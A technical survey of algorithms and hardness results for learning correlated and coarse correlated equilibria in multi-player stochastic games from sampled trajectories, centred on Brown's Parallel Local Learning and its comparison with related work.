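# Learning equilibria from sampled play in sequential games with unknown transitions, and the locking of well-visited states

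## The games, the feedback and the equilibria

A stochastic game, or Markov game, models several players acting over several steps in an environment that their actions change. At each state, the players' joint action determines what each of them earns and the probabilities of the next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953, and it now underlies multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of how several learners improve by trial and error in a shared environment. Much of the theory of these games assumes that the players know the rules. In the learning problem, players who do not know the rules play the same game many times and use what they observe to find a way of playing that none of them would want to abandon.

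*Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (Brown, 2022) gives an algorithm for this problem called Parallel Local Learning. Each player runs a separate learner at every state and step, and locks the estimate of a state's value once play has visited that state often enough. What the algorithm achieves depends on the class of games, the feedback players receive and the definition of equilibrium. Other papers use similar versions of all three that are easy to confuse with Brown's.

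### Stochastic games and their values

Brown's version has $M$ players, $S$ states, $N$ actions for each player and a horizon of $H$ steps. Chance draws the first state. At each step, all players see the current state $x$ and choose their actions simultaneously. Chance then draws a table of rewards $\theta$, with a number between 0 and 1 for every player and every joint action, and a rule $\tau$ that maps the joint action $a$ and the state $x$ to the next state. Player $i$ receives $u_i(a,\theta)$. The states, actions and rewards from all $H$ steps make up one trajectory.

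The distributions of $\theta$ and $\tau$ may change from step to step, so the same state can be a different game at step 5 than at step 2. The natural unit is thus one of the $SH$ pairs $(x,h)$, where $x$ is the state reached at step $h$. The model becomes a Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent acting under uncertainty, if there is only one player, and a one-shot game with noisy payoffs if there is only one step.

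A policy $\pi_i$ for player $i$ names an action at every pair. Once every player has a policy, each pair has a value for player $i$: the reward that $i$ can expect from there to the end. Brown defines it from the last step backwards. At step $H$ only the immediate reward counts,

$$V_i^{\pi}(x,H)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[u_i(a,\theta)\big],$$

and at every earlier step the value of the next pair comes on top,

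$$V_i^{\pi}(x,h)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\tau}\big[u_i(a,\theta)+V_i^{\pi}(\tau(a,x),\,h+1)\big],$$

where $a$ is the joint action that the policies name at $(x,h)$. Since no step pays more than 1, the value at step $h$ lies between 0 and $H-h+1$.

Treating each whole policy as a single action would turn the sequential game into a one-shot game, to which known theory applies, but the one-shot game would be enormous. With $N$ actions, $S$ states and $H$ steps, a player has $N^{SH}$ policies. Two actions, ten states and five steps already give $2^{50}$, more than a thousand trillion. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of players, so twenty players with two actions each have over a million joint actions at a single state. Brown therefore never writes the game down and instead treats it as an oracle that takes the players' actions and returns rewards and a next state.

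### Trees, and the price of turning a stochastic game into one

Game theorists more often write sequential games in extensive form, as a tree. Play starts at the root. Each node belongs to one player or to chance, each branch is a move, and the payoffs are at the leaves. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, contrasts the world states of a stochastic game, which evolve over time, with the nodes of a tree, each of which represents the unique sequence of moves leading to it.

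Information sets represent hidden information by grouping nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart. Suppose two players each place a coin under a hand, heads or tails up. In the tree, player 1 moves first, but player 2's two nodes lie in one information set, so player 2 has to choose without knowing what player 1 did. The usual further assumption is perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they have learned. All nodes in an information set therefore share the same history of that player's own moves, since otherwise the player could tell them apart.

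Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, show how to unroll a stochastic game into such a tree. First, simultaneous moves are put in sequence, so that players choose one after another without seeing the earlier choices, and a chance node then determines the next state, rewards and observations. Any fixed order of players works, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) also notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*. Next, every possible history of the game becomes a separate node. Finally, the nodes at which a player has made the same observations and taken the same actions form one information set. The resulting tree always has perfect recall and is strategically equivalent to the original game.

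The game tree can be much larger than the stochastic game. In a stochastic game, many paths can lead to the same state and share everything that follows, whereas the tree keeps them separate. Suppose there are two players with two actions each, three states and ten steps, and that play can begin at any state and move from any state to any state whatever the players do. The stochastic game has 30 pairs of state and step. The tree has $3\cdot 12^{9}$ histories at the tenth step alone, about 15 billion, because each of the nine earlier steps contributes one of three states and one of four joint actions. There are fewer information sets than histories, but a player who remembers only the states and their own actions still has $3\cdot 6^{9}$ of them at that step, about 30 million.

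The blowup is exponential in $H$, and Brown says this makes existing learning methods for trees impractical for stochastic games, because their complexity grows with the size of the tree. Trees still suit some games. The conversion causes no blowup when only one route leads to each position, and a tree can represent a hand of poker, in which players hold cards that others cannot see, whereas every player sees the state in Brown's model. Brown sets hidden states aside because they make the problem much harder. Even with one player, finding the best policy when states are hidden is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory.

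### What the players see

In the repeated-trajectories setting, the players know neither the rewards nor the transitions. They can only play the game from its first step to its last and then start again. They receive bandit feedback, which means that each player sees the reward and next state that followed the action taken, but not what would have followed another action.

*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) assumes nearly the same kind of access. The players initially know the number of states, the discount factor and their own number of actions. They can choose a joint policy and sample a trajectory from it as often as they like. Some algorithms in this setting rely on a central coordinator who picks everyone's policy and reads the whole trajectory. In Brown's algorithm, each player learns independently from their own rewards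 and the states, which everyone can see. The guarantee holds only if all players run the same algorithm, because efficient learning with low regret against arbitrary opponents is infeasible.

Related work assumes two more generous kinds of access. *Simple Uncoupled No-regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-form Correlated Equilibrium* (2022) assumes full-information feedback, in which each player knows their own payoffs, the probabilities of all chance moves and the strategies the others have just used, and so can compute what every alternative would have earned. The other kind is a simulator, which lets the learner choose any state, step and joint action and draw as many samples there as needed. The earlier result closest to Brown's, by Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Satinder Singh in 2000, depends on a simulator. Adding states to the game does not slow that algorithm down, but its running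 time grows exponentially with each extra player or step.

With a simulator, the learner can request data about any pair $(x,h)$. With trajectories, the number of visits to $(x,h)$ depends on what all the players do at steps 1 to $h-1$, which changes as they learn. A small change in the estimated value of a late state can change how they play at an early one, leaving some third state with few visits. Brown gives a simple algorithm for the simulator case whose running time is polynomial in $M$, $N$, $S$, $H$ and $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error allowed in the equilibrium. Parallel Local Learning is an attempt to imitate that algorithm without a simulator.

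### Regret and equilibrium in a single step

Regret measures how much a player could have gained by acting otherwise. Suppose that over $T$ rounds a player takes actions $a^1,\dots,a^T$, and let $b^t_a$ be what action $a$ would have paid in round $t$. External regret compares the player's earnings with the best single action,

$$\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T} b^t_{a}-\sum_{t=1}^{T} b^t_{a^t}.$$

Swap regret compares them with the best rule $f$ that replaces each action, wherever the player used it, by some substitute,

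$$\max_{f}\sum_{t=1}^{T} b^t_{f(a^t)}-\sum_{t=1}^{T} b^t_{a^t}.$$

A rule that replaces everything by the same action is one of the permitted rules, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret. It can be much larger. Consider 100 rounds in which a player alternates between two of three actions:

| Rounds | Action taken | Red pays | Blue pays | Green pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Red | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
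| Even | Blue | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The player earns 50 points. Playing green in every round would also have earned 50, and playing only red or only blue would have earned 25, so external regret is zero. But switching to green in every round where the player chose red would have earned 75, so swap regret is 25, or a quarter of a point per round.

The main equilibrium concepts differ in the same way. Imagine a mediator who draws a joint action from a distribution $D$ and tells each player privately which part is theirs. The distribution is an $\epsilon$-correlated equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every rule $f$ for replacing recommendations,

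$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\big[u_i(f(a_i),a_{-i})\big]-\epsilon,$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone else. In a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) the player has to decide before hearing the recommendation, so the condition covers only rules that always give the same action. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' draws are independent; a recommendation then carries no news about the others, and the two conditions coincide.

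When the mediator picks one of the $T$ recorded rounds at random, the record is an $\epsilon$-correlated equilibrium if every player's average swap regret over those rounds is at most $\epsilon$, because the regret bound and the equilibrium condition are the same inequality. If only external regret is small, the record is an approximate CCE. The player in the table, for example, would willingly commit to the mediator's scheme in advance but would switch to green when told red.

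The game "Bach or Stravinsky" shows what correlation adds. Two people want to go to the same concert but prefer different ones. Their payoffs are 2 and 1 if both go to Bach, 1 and 2 if both go to Stravinsky, and 0 each if they go separately. If a mediator tosses a fair coin and sends both to the same concert, each gets 1.5 on average and neither has reason to disobey. In the Nash equilibrium where they randomise independently, they often end up at different concerts and average only 2/3 each.

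### Why Nash equilibrium is not the target

In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, Nash equilibria are easy to compute, and most of the efficient learning algorithms for stochastic games have aimed to find them. Outside such special classes, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two players in a single-step game. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but no polynomial-time method is known for the hardest of them. One-shot games are a special case of stochastic games, so stochastic games are at least as hard. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute. A linear program finds them in polynomial time when the game is small enough to write down, and players can also reach one without writing the game down if each keeps their own swap regret low. With many players, the game is too large to write down, so only the second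 method works.

Besides computation, *Simple Uncoupled No-regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-form Correlated Equilibrium* notes that a game may have several Nash equilibria and that players who cannot communicate have no obvious way to settle on the same one. The best total payoff under a Nash equilibrium can also be arbitrarily lower than the best under a correlated equilibrium.

Relaxing Nash to a correlated concept does not by itself make equilibria easy to compute. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that even a CCE is PPAD-hard to approximate in a discounted stochastic game if players must behave the same way at a state regardless of the step and the result must be an approximate equilibrium from every state. This holds even for two players who take turns. Brown's policies may depend on the step, which allows computation backwards from the end of the game.

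### Equilibria over several steps

In a game with several steps, the timing of the mediator's recommendations matters. *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2008) defined the concept that became standard for game trees with perfect recall. The mediator draws a move for every information set before the game starts, but a player learns each move only on reaching its information set. An extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE) is a distribution over these moves under which no player gains by disobeying. The normal-form correlated equilibrium is stricter because players see their entire recommended policy in advance and must still want to follow it.

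Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) use a small example in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* to show that the two notions differ. Before "Bach or Stravinsky", player 1 can either take 5/4 and end the game or go on to the concert game, where the mediator tosses the fair coin. Going on is worth 3/2 on average, so player 1 goes on if the recommendation for the concert game is revealed only there, and the scheme is an EFCE. If player 1 reads the whole plan beforehand, however, they take the 5/4 whenever the plan is Stravinsky, which pays them only 1, so the scheme is no longer an equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for the stricter notion, but it requires the rules of the game and a fixed number of players. They also show that the problem with many players is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium if recommendations are independent across states.

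Brown carries the coarse notion and the EFCE over to stochastic games. Let $D$ be a distribution over policy profiles and $p_0$ the distribution of the first state. $D$ is an $\epsilon$-approximate normal-form CCE if for every player $i$ and every fixed policy $\psi_i$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_i^{\pi}(x,1)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[V_i^{\pi,\psi_i}(x,1)\big]-\epsilon H,$$

where $x$ is a draw from $p_0$, $\pi$ a draw from $D$, and $V_i^{\pi,\psi_i}$ the value to player $i$ of playing $\psi_i$ while the others follow $\pi$. For the EFCE, a swap function $f(a_i,x,h)$ takes the place of the fixed policy. It may replace the recommended action by another, depending on the recommendation, the state and the step. Its value follows the recursion given earlier, with the substitute action deciding both the reward and the next state:

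$$V_i^{\pi,f}(x,h)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\tau}\big[u_i(f(a_i,x,h),a_{-i},\theta)+V_i^{\pi,f}(x',h+1)\big],\qquad x'=\tau\big((f(a_i,x,h),a_{-i}),x\big).$$

$D$ is an $\epsilon$-EFCE if for every player and every such $f$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_i^{\pi}(x,1)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[V_i^{\pi,f}(x,1)\big]-\epsilon H.$$

Total rewards can reach $H$, and the factor $H$ on the right makes $\epsilon$ a bound on the average gain per step from deviating. In a game of ten steps, a 0.01-EFCE therefore lets a player gain up to 0.1 in total. Many other papers bound the total gain instead. Comparing them with Brown requires replacing Brown's $\epsilon$ with $\epsilon/H$, which multiplies any bound that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ by $H^2$.

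Every $\epsilon$-EFCE is also an $\epsilon$-approximate normal-form CCE. To prove this, Brown fixes a policy $\psi_i$ and sets $f(a_i,x,h)=\psi_i(x,h)$ for every recommendation $a_i$. This $f$ ignores the mediator and plays $\psi_i$, so it has the same value as $\psi_i$ at every pair $(x,h)$, and the EFCE inequality for $f$ is the CCE inequality for $\psi_i$. The converse fails even at $H=1$, where the CCE condition bounds external regret and the EFCE condition bounds swap regret.

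Brown's EFCE adapts the original definition. In the formulation that *Simple Uncoupled No-regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-form Correlated Equilibrium* uses for trees, a player who disobeys once receives no further recommendations from the mediator and follows their own plan from then on. Brown's deviator keeps receiving recommendations and may swap any of them, but cannot take earlier ones into account. In general, each kind of deviator can do something that the other cannot. This difference does not matter for the equilibria that Brown constructs, because the recommendations at different pairs are drawn independently. Earlier recommendations then give no information about what the other players will do later, so remembering them does not help a deviator, and losing the later recommendations can only hurt. If a distribution of this kind satisfies Brown's condition, the same bound on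 the total gain therefore holds for the deviations in the original definition.

Both of Brown's conditions measure gains from the start of the game, so they do not require sensible play at states the equilibrium rarely reaches. A stricter condition would require that no player can gain from any state onwards. An equilibrium that meets this condition is easy to compute when the rules are known, but Daskalakis and colleagues point out that it cannot be learned from trajectories. If chance almost never leads to a state, a learner cannot find out what happens there in any practical number of plays.

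### A game of two steps

When the rules are known, backward induction solves a stochastic game. It starts at the last step, finding a correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game at each state and recording its value to each player. It then moves back one step, adds those values to the immediate rewards of the actions that lead to them, and solves the resulting one-shot games, repeating this until it reaches the first step. Drawing the recommendations independently at each state and step gives an extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE).

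A game with two players and two steps illustrates this. At step 1, only player 1 has a choice. Left gives player 1 a reward of 0.3 and leads to state A, while Right gives 0 and leads to state B. Player 2 receives nothing at this step. At step 2, the players play matching pennies. Each shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins the prize if the coins match, while player 2 wins it if they differ. The prize is 1 at A and 0.4 at B.

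At state A, let $p_{HT}$ be the probability that the mediator recommends heads to player 1 and tails to player 2, and define $p_{HH}$, $p_{TH}$ and $p_{TT}$ similarly. Player 1, told heads, obeys only if player 2 is at least as likely to show heads as tails, so $p_{HH}\ge p_{HT}$. Player 2, told tails, wants a mismatch, so $p_{HT}\ge p_{TT}$. The other two recommendations give $p_{TT}\ge p_{TH}$ and $p_{TH}\ge p_{HH}$. Together, the four inequalities force the probabilities to be equal, so each is one quarter. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore for both players to toss fair coins, as Garrido-Merchán also finds at the matching-pennies state of a two-state game solved by hand. State A is thus worth 0.5 to player 1, and by the same argument B is worth 0.2.

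At step 1, Left is worth $0.3+0.5=0.8$ to player 1 and Right is worth $0+0.2=0.2$, so the mediator recommends Left. The game is then worth 0.8 to player 1 and 0.5 to player 2. An approximate equilibrium may be a little worse. If the mediator recommended Right one time in ten, with fair coins at both states, player 1 could gain $0.1\times 0.6=0.06$ by always going Left. Since $H=2$, this gain equals $0.03H$, which makes the recommendations a 0.03-EFCE.

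If the mediator always recommends Left, play never reaches B. The equilibrium condition then does not restrict what the mediator recommends at B, because player 1 would get only 0.4 by going Right, even by winning every time there. Players who have to learn the game do not know this at first. Trying Right once shows them that it gives no reward at step 1, but the reward at a single step can be as high as 1, so as far as they know B could be better than the 0.8 from Left. They have to visit B often enough to learn that its value is only 0.2.

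## Why guarantees against every opponent are out of reach

Players who repeat a one-shot game reach a correlated equilibrium or a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) if each keeps their own regret low. They can do this without knowing anything about one another, because there are algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever the other players do. The argument depends only on the algorithms' regret, so any of them can be used as a black box.

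The argument carries over to stochastic games if whole policies take the place of actions. If each player's regret over $T$ trajectories is at most $\epsilon T$, a random draw from the $T$ policy profiles is an $\epsilon$-CCE. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, note that the converse also holds. But the standard algorithms for one-shot games would have to keep a weight for each of the $N^{SH}$ policies. Players need a method that exploits the game's structure, and most of that structure is lost when opponents can change their play.

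### Changing opponents look like changing transitions

While the opponents' policies stay fixed, a single player faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) write it out in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*. In trajectory $t$, player $i$'s action $a_i$ at the pair $(x,h)$ leads to state $x'$ with probability

$$P_i^t(x'\mid x,h,a_i)=\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\big[\Pr\big(\tau((a_i,a_{-i}),x)=x'\big)\big],$$

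where $a_{-i}$ is a draw from the opponents' policies in that trajectory. When the opponents change their policies, these probabilities change too, although the rules of the game do not.

Suppose play moves to a good state if two players' coins match and to a bad one if they differ. Against an opponent who shows heads 90% of the time, playing heads leads to the good state with probability 0.9. If the opponent switches to showing tails 90% of the time, that probability falls to 0.1, and the player's records of where playing heads leads become misleading.

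Changing rewards do much less harm than changing transitions. With fixed transitions, a policy reaches each pair and takes each action there with a fixed probability. These probabilities form the policy's occupancy measure, and the policy's value is the sum of each probability times the matching reward. A learner can therefore optimise over occupancy measures, which have only $SHN$ entries, without listing the policies. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026) explain in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* that this fails once transitions change, because the same policy may be likely to reach a state in one trajectory and unlikely to reach it in the next, so it no longer has a single occupancy measure.

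In the adversarial MDP problem, an adversary chooses new rewards and transitions for every trajectory. The learner's regret is the difference between the total reward of the best single policy for the whole sequence and the learner's own total reward. An algorithm that kept this regret low would be safe against any opponents in a stochastic game.

### From a logical formula to decision processes

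Brown proves a hardness result for this problem when the horizon is at least three. The result assumes that NP is not contained in BPP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Under this assumption, for any $\delta>0$, no algorithm with polynomial-time computation per trajectory has regret of order $T^{1-\delta}\,\mathrm{poly}(S)$ against the best non-stationary policy (one whose actions can depend on the state and the step).

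The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A formula consists of clauses such as "$x$ or not $y$ or $z$", each with three literals, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause. Brown turns each variable into a state, adds a state called "done", and uses "true" and "false" as the actions.

For the clause above, one decision process starts at state $x$. If the learner plays "true", the clause holds, so it receives a reward of 1 and moves to "done" for the rest of the trajectory. If it plays "false", it moves to $y$ at step 2. At $y$, "false" earns the reward because the literal is "not $y$", while "true" leads to $z$ at step 3. At $z$, "true" earns 1 and "false" earns nothing. The learner therefore gets no reward only if it plays false, true, false, the one combination that violates the clause.

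Brown creates such a process for each of the six orderings of the three literals, so a formula with $m$ clauses gives $6m$ processes on the same states. A policy that plays a satisfying assignment at every step earns 1 in all of them. Brown includes every ordering because a non-stationary policy can give the same variable different truth values at different steps. Brown argues that such a policy still defines one assignment for each ordering, so it must miss at least one reward if the formula is unsatisfiable.

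The printed proof has a gap here. A variable can come first in one clause and second in another, so even within one ordering the policy may use two different values for it. Take four variables and all 20 clauses that contain zero, two or three unnegated literals. No assignment satisfies them all:

- If at most one variable is true, three are false, and the clause with those three unnegated fails.
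- If two are true, the clause with the two false variables unnegated and a true one negated fails.
- If three or four are true, a clause with three negated literals fails.

Yet the policy "false at step 1, true afterwards" earns 1 in all 120 processes. It could fail only in a process where the first literal is unnegated and the other two are negated, and there is no such process because no clause in the formula has exactly one unnegated literal.

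Four extra processes per variable reward a policy for giving the variable the same value at steps 1, 2 and 3. One starts at $x$ and gives a reward if the learner plays "true" at step 1 or, failing that, "false" when play returns to $x$ at step 2. Another gives a reward for "false" at step 1 or "true" at step 2. A policy earns both rewards only if it gives $x$ the same value at both steps, and two similar processes compare steps 2 and 3. A policy that earns 1 in every process therefore contains a single satisfying assignment. With $n$ variables, the best policy for an unsatisfiable formula averages at most $1-1/(6m+4n)$. Deciding whether a policy can earn full reward is therefore NP-complete, as Brown claimed.

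Brown also derives a stronger statement about approximation. Random truth values satisfy 7/8 of the clauses on average, since only one of the eight combinations of values for a clause's variables violates it. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that it is NP-hard to do better by any fixed margin. Brown concludes that it is NP-hard to find a policy that earns more than a fraction $7/8+\epsilon$ of the best possible reward. This conclusion relies on the same faulty step. The extra processes do not justify the figure 7/8, because they change the share of rewards that a policy loses when it violates a clause.

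The last part of the proof, an online-to-batch reduction, turns a learning algorithm into a solver for the formula. Suppose an algorithm had regret $T^{1-\delta}S^k$ for some constant $k$. If it plays $T$ trajectories, each in a process drawn at random from the list, its average regret is $T^{-\delta}S^k$, which becomes as small as desired once $T$ is a large enough polynomial in $S$. If the formula is satisfiable, the best policy earns 1 every time, so the algorithm must come close to 1 on average, and with high probability one can extract a single policy that does too. To beat 7/8, Brown needs only an average regret that tends to zero. With the repaired list, the average regret has to fall below about $1/(6m+4n)$, which takes more trajectories but still polynomially many. Randomising does not help the learner, because the average reward is linear in the probabilities used at any one pair,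 so switching to the best action at one pair after another never lowers it.

An opponent in a stochastic game can produce all these processes by choosing, at each state, which truth value ends the trajectory successfully and which variable comes next. The opponent also needs one move to select the first variable, so the theorem holds for games with a horizon of at least four.

In 2013, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues had shown in *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* that the problem is at least as hard as learning parity with noise. In that task, a learner uses training data with some wrong labels to predict whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Cryptographers build encryption schemes on its presumed difficulty, but nobody has shown it to be NP-hard. The 2013 construction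 also needs a horizon that grows in proportion to the number of states, whereas Brown's theorem needs a weaker assumption and a horizon of only three steps. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also found that their hardness result requires the adversary to control both the transitions and the losses, since efficient algorithms exist when either is random.

### Learners who remember the trajectory

Brown states the theorem for all polynomial-time algorithms, but the proof covers only those that choose actions using only the current state and step. Suppose that no two clauses of a 3-SAT formula share the same three variables. A learner that remembers the two variables already visited can identify the clause at step 3 and choose the value that satisfies it. This learner can earn full reward even if the formula is unsatisfiable, so a high reward no longer shows that the formula is satisfiable.

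Such memory is manageable at short horizons. With ten states, two actions and three steps, a learner who remembers all earlier states and their own actions has to distinguish at most $10+200+4{,}000=4{,}210$ situations. These form a tree with perfect recall, on which efficient algorithms keep regret low against any opponent, because only one sequence of the learner's own choices leads to each situation. The black-box approach can therefore still work for games with a small fixed horizon if players use memory. At ten steps, however, the last step alone has up to $10\cdot 20^9$ situations, about five trillion.

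Learners with memory also fail when the horizon $H$ is long. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an algorithm for adversarial transitions with regret of order $\sqrt{(SN)^H T}$ against the best policy with memory, and a matching lower bound. Schlisselberg and colleagues cite earlier proofs that under bandit feedback the regret must be exponential in $H$ even against the best policy without memory. More computing power would not help, because the trajectories do not contain enough information.

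The exponential cost comes from the steps at which transitions change. If they change at only $\Lambda$ known steps, Schlisselberg and colleagues obtain regret of roughly

$$\sqrt{H^2\,T\,S^{2\Lambda+1}N^{\Lambda+1}}$$

against the best policy with memory. For fixed transitions, $\Lambda=0$ and the bound is polynomial in everything.

### When everyone runs the same algorithm

Players who want an equilibrium can agree on an algorithm that reaches one when all of them run it, so they do not need guarantees against every opponent. Hardness results for arbitrary opponents do not rule out such algorithms, and Parallel Local Learning is one. But it does not keep regret low while the players are learning.

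Foster and colleagues asked whether a common algorithm could reach an equilibrium while giving every player sublinear regret. They measure regret against deviations with memory, which can earn much more than deviations without it. Their example has one state and two steps. Player 2 picks one of two actions at random and repeats it at the second step. Player 1 earns 1/2 at step 1 if player 2 chooses the first action, and 1/2 at step 2 for matching player 2's action. Without memory, player 1 can only guess at step 2 and averages 1/2 in total. But the reward at step 1 reveals player 2's action, so a player with memory always matches at step 2 and averages 3/4.

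In two-player games, no polynomial-time algorithm can produce a sequence of memoryless policies that gives both players sublinear regret of this kind, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. With three players, the result extends to policies with memory, under a slightly stronger assumption. Both theorems hold even if a central computer knows the rules and chooses everyone's policies, as long as the players randomise independently within each trajectory.

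To prove the two-player result, Foster and colleagues take an arbitrary one-shot game and let the players repeat it for $H$ steps, with the state recording their latest actions. Suppose some algorithm produced $T$ policy profiles with low regret for both players. A player who deviates from a random draw of these profiles can watch the opponent's early moves, work out roughly which profile is in use, and play a best response from then on. This takes on the order of $\log T/\epsilon^2$ steps. Since regret is low, the deviation cannot gain much, so at some state and step one of the profiles must already prescribe an approximate Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. Checking all $HST$ candidates would find that equilibrium, which is a PPAD-hard problem.

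This argument runs into difficulty when policies have memory, because the other player can punish whoever deviates. The three-player proof therefore adds a "kibitzer", who names a player and suggests an action. The kibitzer receives whatever that player would have gained by following the suggestion, and the player loses the same amount. The others cannot hold the kibitzer's reward below zero, so punishment does not work. Another theorem shows that unknown games with $m$ players require a number of queries exponential in $m$, even with unlimited computing power, unless the sequence of policies is itself exponentially long.

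These theorems don't cover Brown's equilibria, which mix over too many policy profiles to be written as a short list. Parallel Local Learning keeps a record of joint actions at every pair and draws from each record independently. With 100 entries at each of 30 pairs, this gives up to $100^{30}$ different profiles. Because the draws are independent, the opponents' early moves give no information about their later ones, and the deviation in the proof depends on that information. To play such an equilibrium, the players need shared random numbers so that they all use the same entry. With these, they can learn first and then play the equilibrium in all later trajectories. Brown shows that the regret of this combined procedure grows only as $T^{6/7}$, up to logarithmic factors, although the bound also contains a factor exponential in the horizon.

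Foster and colleagues report that Liad Erez and others found an algorithm in 2022 whose regret grows as $T^{3/4}$ when every player runs it. The regret is measured against a weaker benchmark, in which deviations may depend only on the state and step. Brown's hardness theorem uses the same benchmark, so low regret is possible here because the opponents cooperate. The algorithm assumes that the players know the rules of the game.

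In 2026, Yorulmaz and colleagues gave an algorithm for independent learners that also covers deviations with memory. After $T$ trajectories, the error of its CCE is of order $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$. Reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes about $\epsilon^{-(H+1/3)}$ trajectories, ignoring constants, which is about 20 billion for $\epsilon=0.1$ and ten steps ($H=10$). This version assumes that after each trajectory players learn the exact expected remaining reward of each of their actions at every state. A second version learns from trajectories alone, but needs an assumption about how easily play reaches the states.

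In discounted games, rewards far in the future count for little, so players can ignore everything after a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The time needed then becomes quasi-polynomial, which is more than any polynomial but far less than exponential. The same paper also proves that, if some problems in PPAD require nearly exponential time, independent learners cannot reach polynomially small error in polynomial time, whatever the discount factor.

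Low swap regret over whole policies would lead to normal-form correlated equilibrium, where players see all their recommendations in advance. Anagnostides and colleagues compute one by a different method, in time of order $S(NH/\epsilon)^{O(M)}$ for $M$ players. Their algorithm works backwards through the game, using at each state only correlated equilibria in which each player expects nearly the same payoff after every recommendation. This excludes the fair coin between Bach and Stravinsky, since player 1 expects 2 after one recommendation and 1 after the other, but allows always recommending Bach. The algorithm tries a grid of possible payoffs and solves a linear program for each. It needs the rules of the game, so it does not help independent learners. When there are many players and recommendations are independent across states, as Brown's are, the hardness result holds even with two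 steps and two actions per player.

### Games in which one player controls the transitions

The black-box route does work in single-controller games, where everyone's actions affect the rewards but only the controller's actions affect the next state. The controller's unknown transitions therefore stay fixed, and only its rewards change as the other players, whom Brown calls followers, change their play. Occupancy measures work in this setting. Brown has the controller use Shifted Bandits U-CO-REPS, an algorithm that Aviv Rosenberg and Yishay Mansour published in 2019. It keeps regret low here under bandit feedback.

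The followers' problem is simpler still because their actions don't affect where play goes next. They can therefore ignore future rewards and treat each pair as a separate one-shot problem. Each follower runs a swap-regret learner at every pair. All these learners choose an action before each trajectory. Afterwards, those at the pairs reached in play record the observed reward, and the others record zero. Each learner's guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards, so it still holds if the controller visits a state often at first and rarely later. A follower's regret at one step is the sum of its regrets at the $S$ states, so the target for each learner's average regret is proportional to $\epsilon/S$.

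All players restart their algorithms at regular intervals, which turns bounds on expected regret into bounds that hold with high probability. The analysis of the followers requires a number of trajectories proportional to $S^2N^3/\epsilon^4$, up to logarithmic factors, and the analysis of the controller requires a number polynomial in $S$, $N$, $H$ and $1/\epsilon$. With high probability, the distribution of a random draw from the policy profiles played is then an $\epsilon$-CCE in Brown's sense. This guarantee covers deviations to a fixed policy that depends only on the state and step. A player who deviates using memory may still gain, as in the one-state example of Foster and colleagues, where no player affects the transitions.

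*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games with a Single Controller* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding a coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete in discounted games where one player controls the transitions, when the mediator's recommendations must depend only on the current state. This holds even with two players, two actions each and a fixed discount factor. Earlier hardness proofs for this kind of equilibrium, including that of Daskalakis and colleagues, used games in which control of the transitions alternates between the players. The new result shows that the problem is hard even without this alternation.

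Farina and colleagues point out that regret minimisation remains efficient in these games because its output has a different form, in which the players use a common random seed to pick one of the recorded policy profiles and follow it throughout. Each profile depends only on the state, but the seed links what the players do at different states and on different visits to the same state. A mediator who sees only the current state cannot reproduce these links.

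## Estimating values and regrets at a single state

At the last step of a stochastic game, the players' actions affect only their rewards. Each state there is a one-shot game that the players repeat whenever a trajectory reaches it. If they all keep their swap regret low over these visits, the empirical distribution of their joint actions is an approximate correlated equilibrium. But the rewards are random on each visit, so regret computed from them reflects luck as well as the players' choices. Players at earlier steps also need an estimate of the state's value, which a regret bound alone does not provide.

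### Games with noisy rewards

Brown calls the problem at one state a game with stochastic rewards. In each round the players choose their actions simultaneously, chance draws a reward table $\theta$ from a fixed distribution, and player $i$ sees only their own reward $u_i(a,\theta)$. The draws are independent across rounds, but within a round the noise may be correlated across players in any way. An $\epsilon$-correlated equilibrium of the noisy game is an $\epsilon$-correlated equilibrium of the ordinary game whose rewards are the average table $\bar\theta$. For example, matching pennies for a prize of 0.4 has the same equilibrium as matching pennies for a prize of 1 that is paid out 40% of the time.

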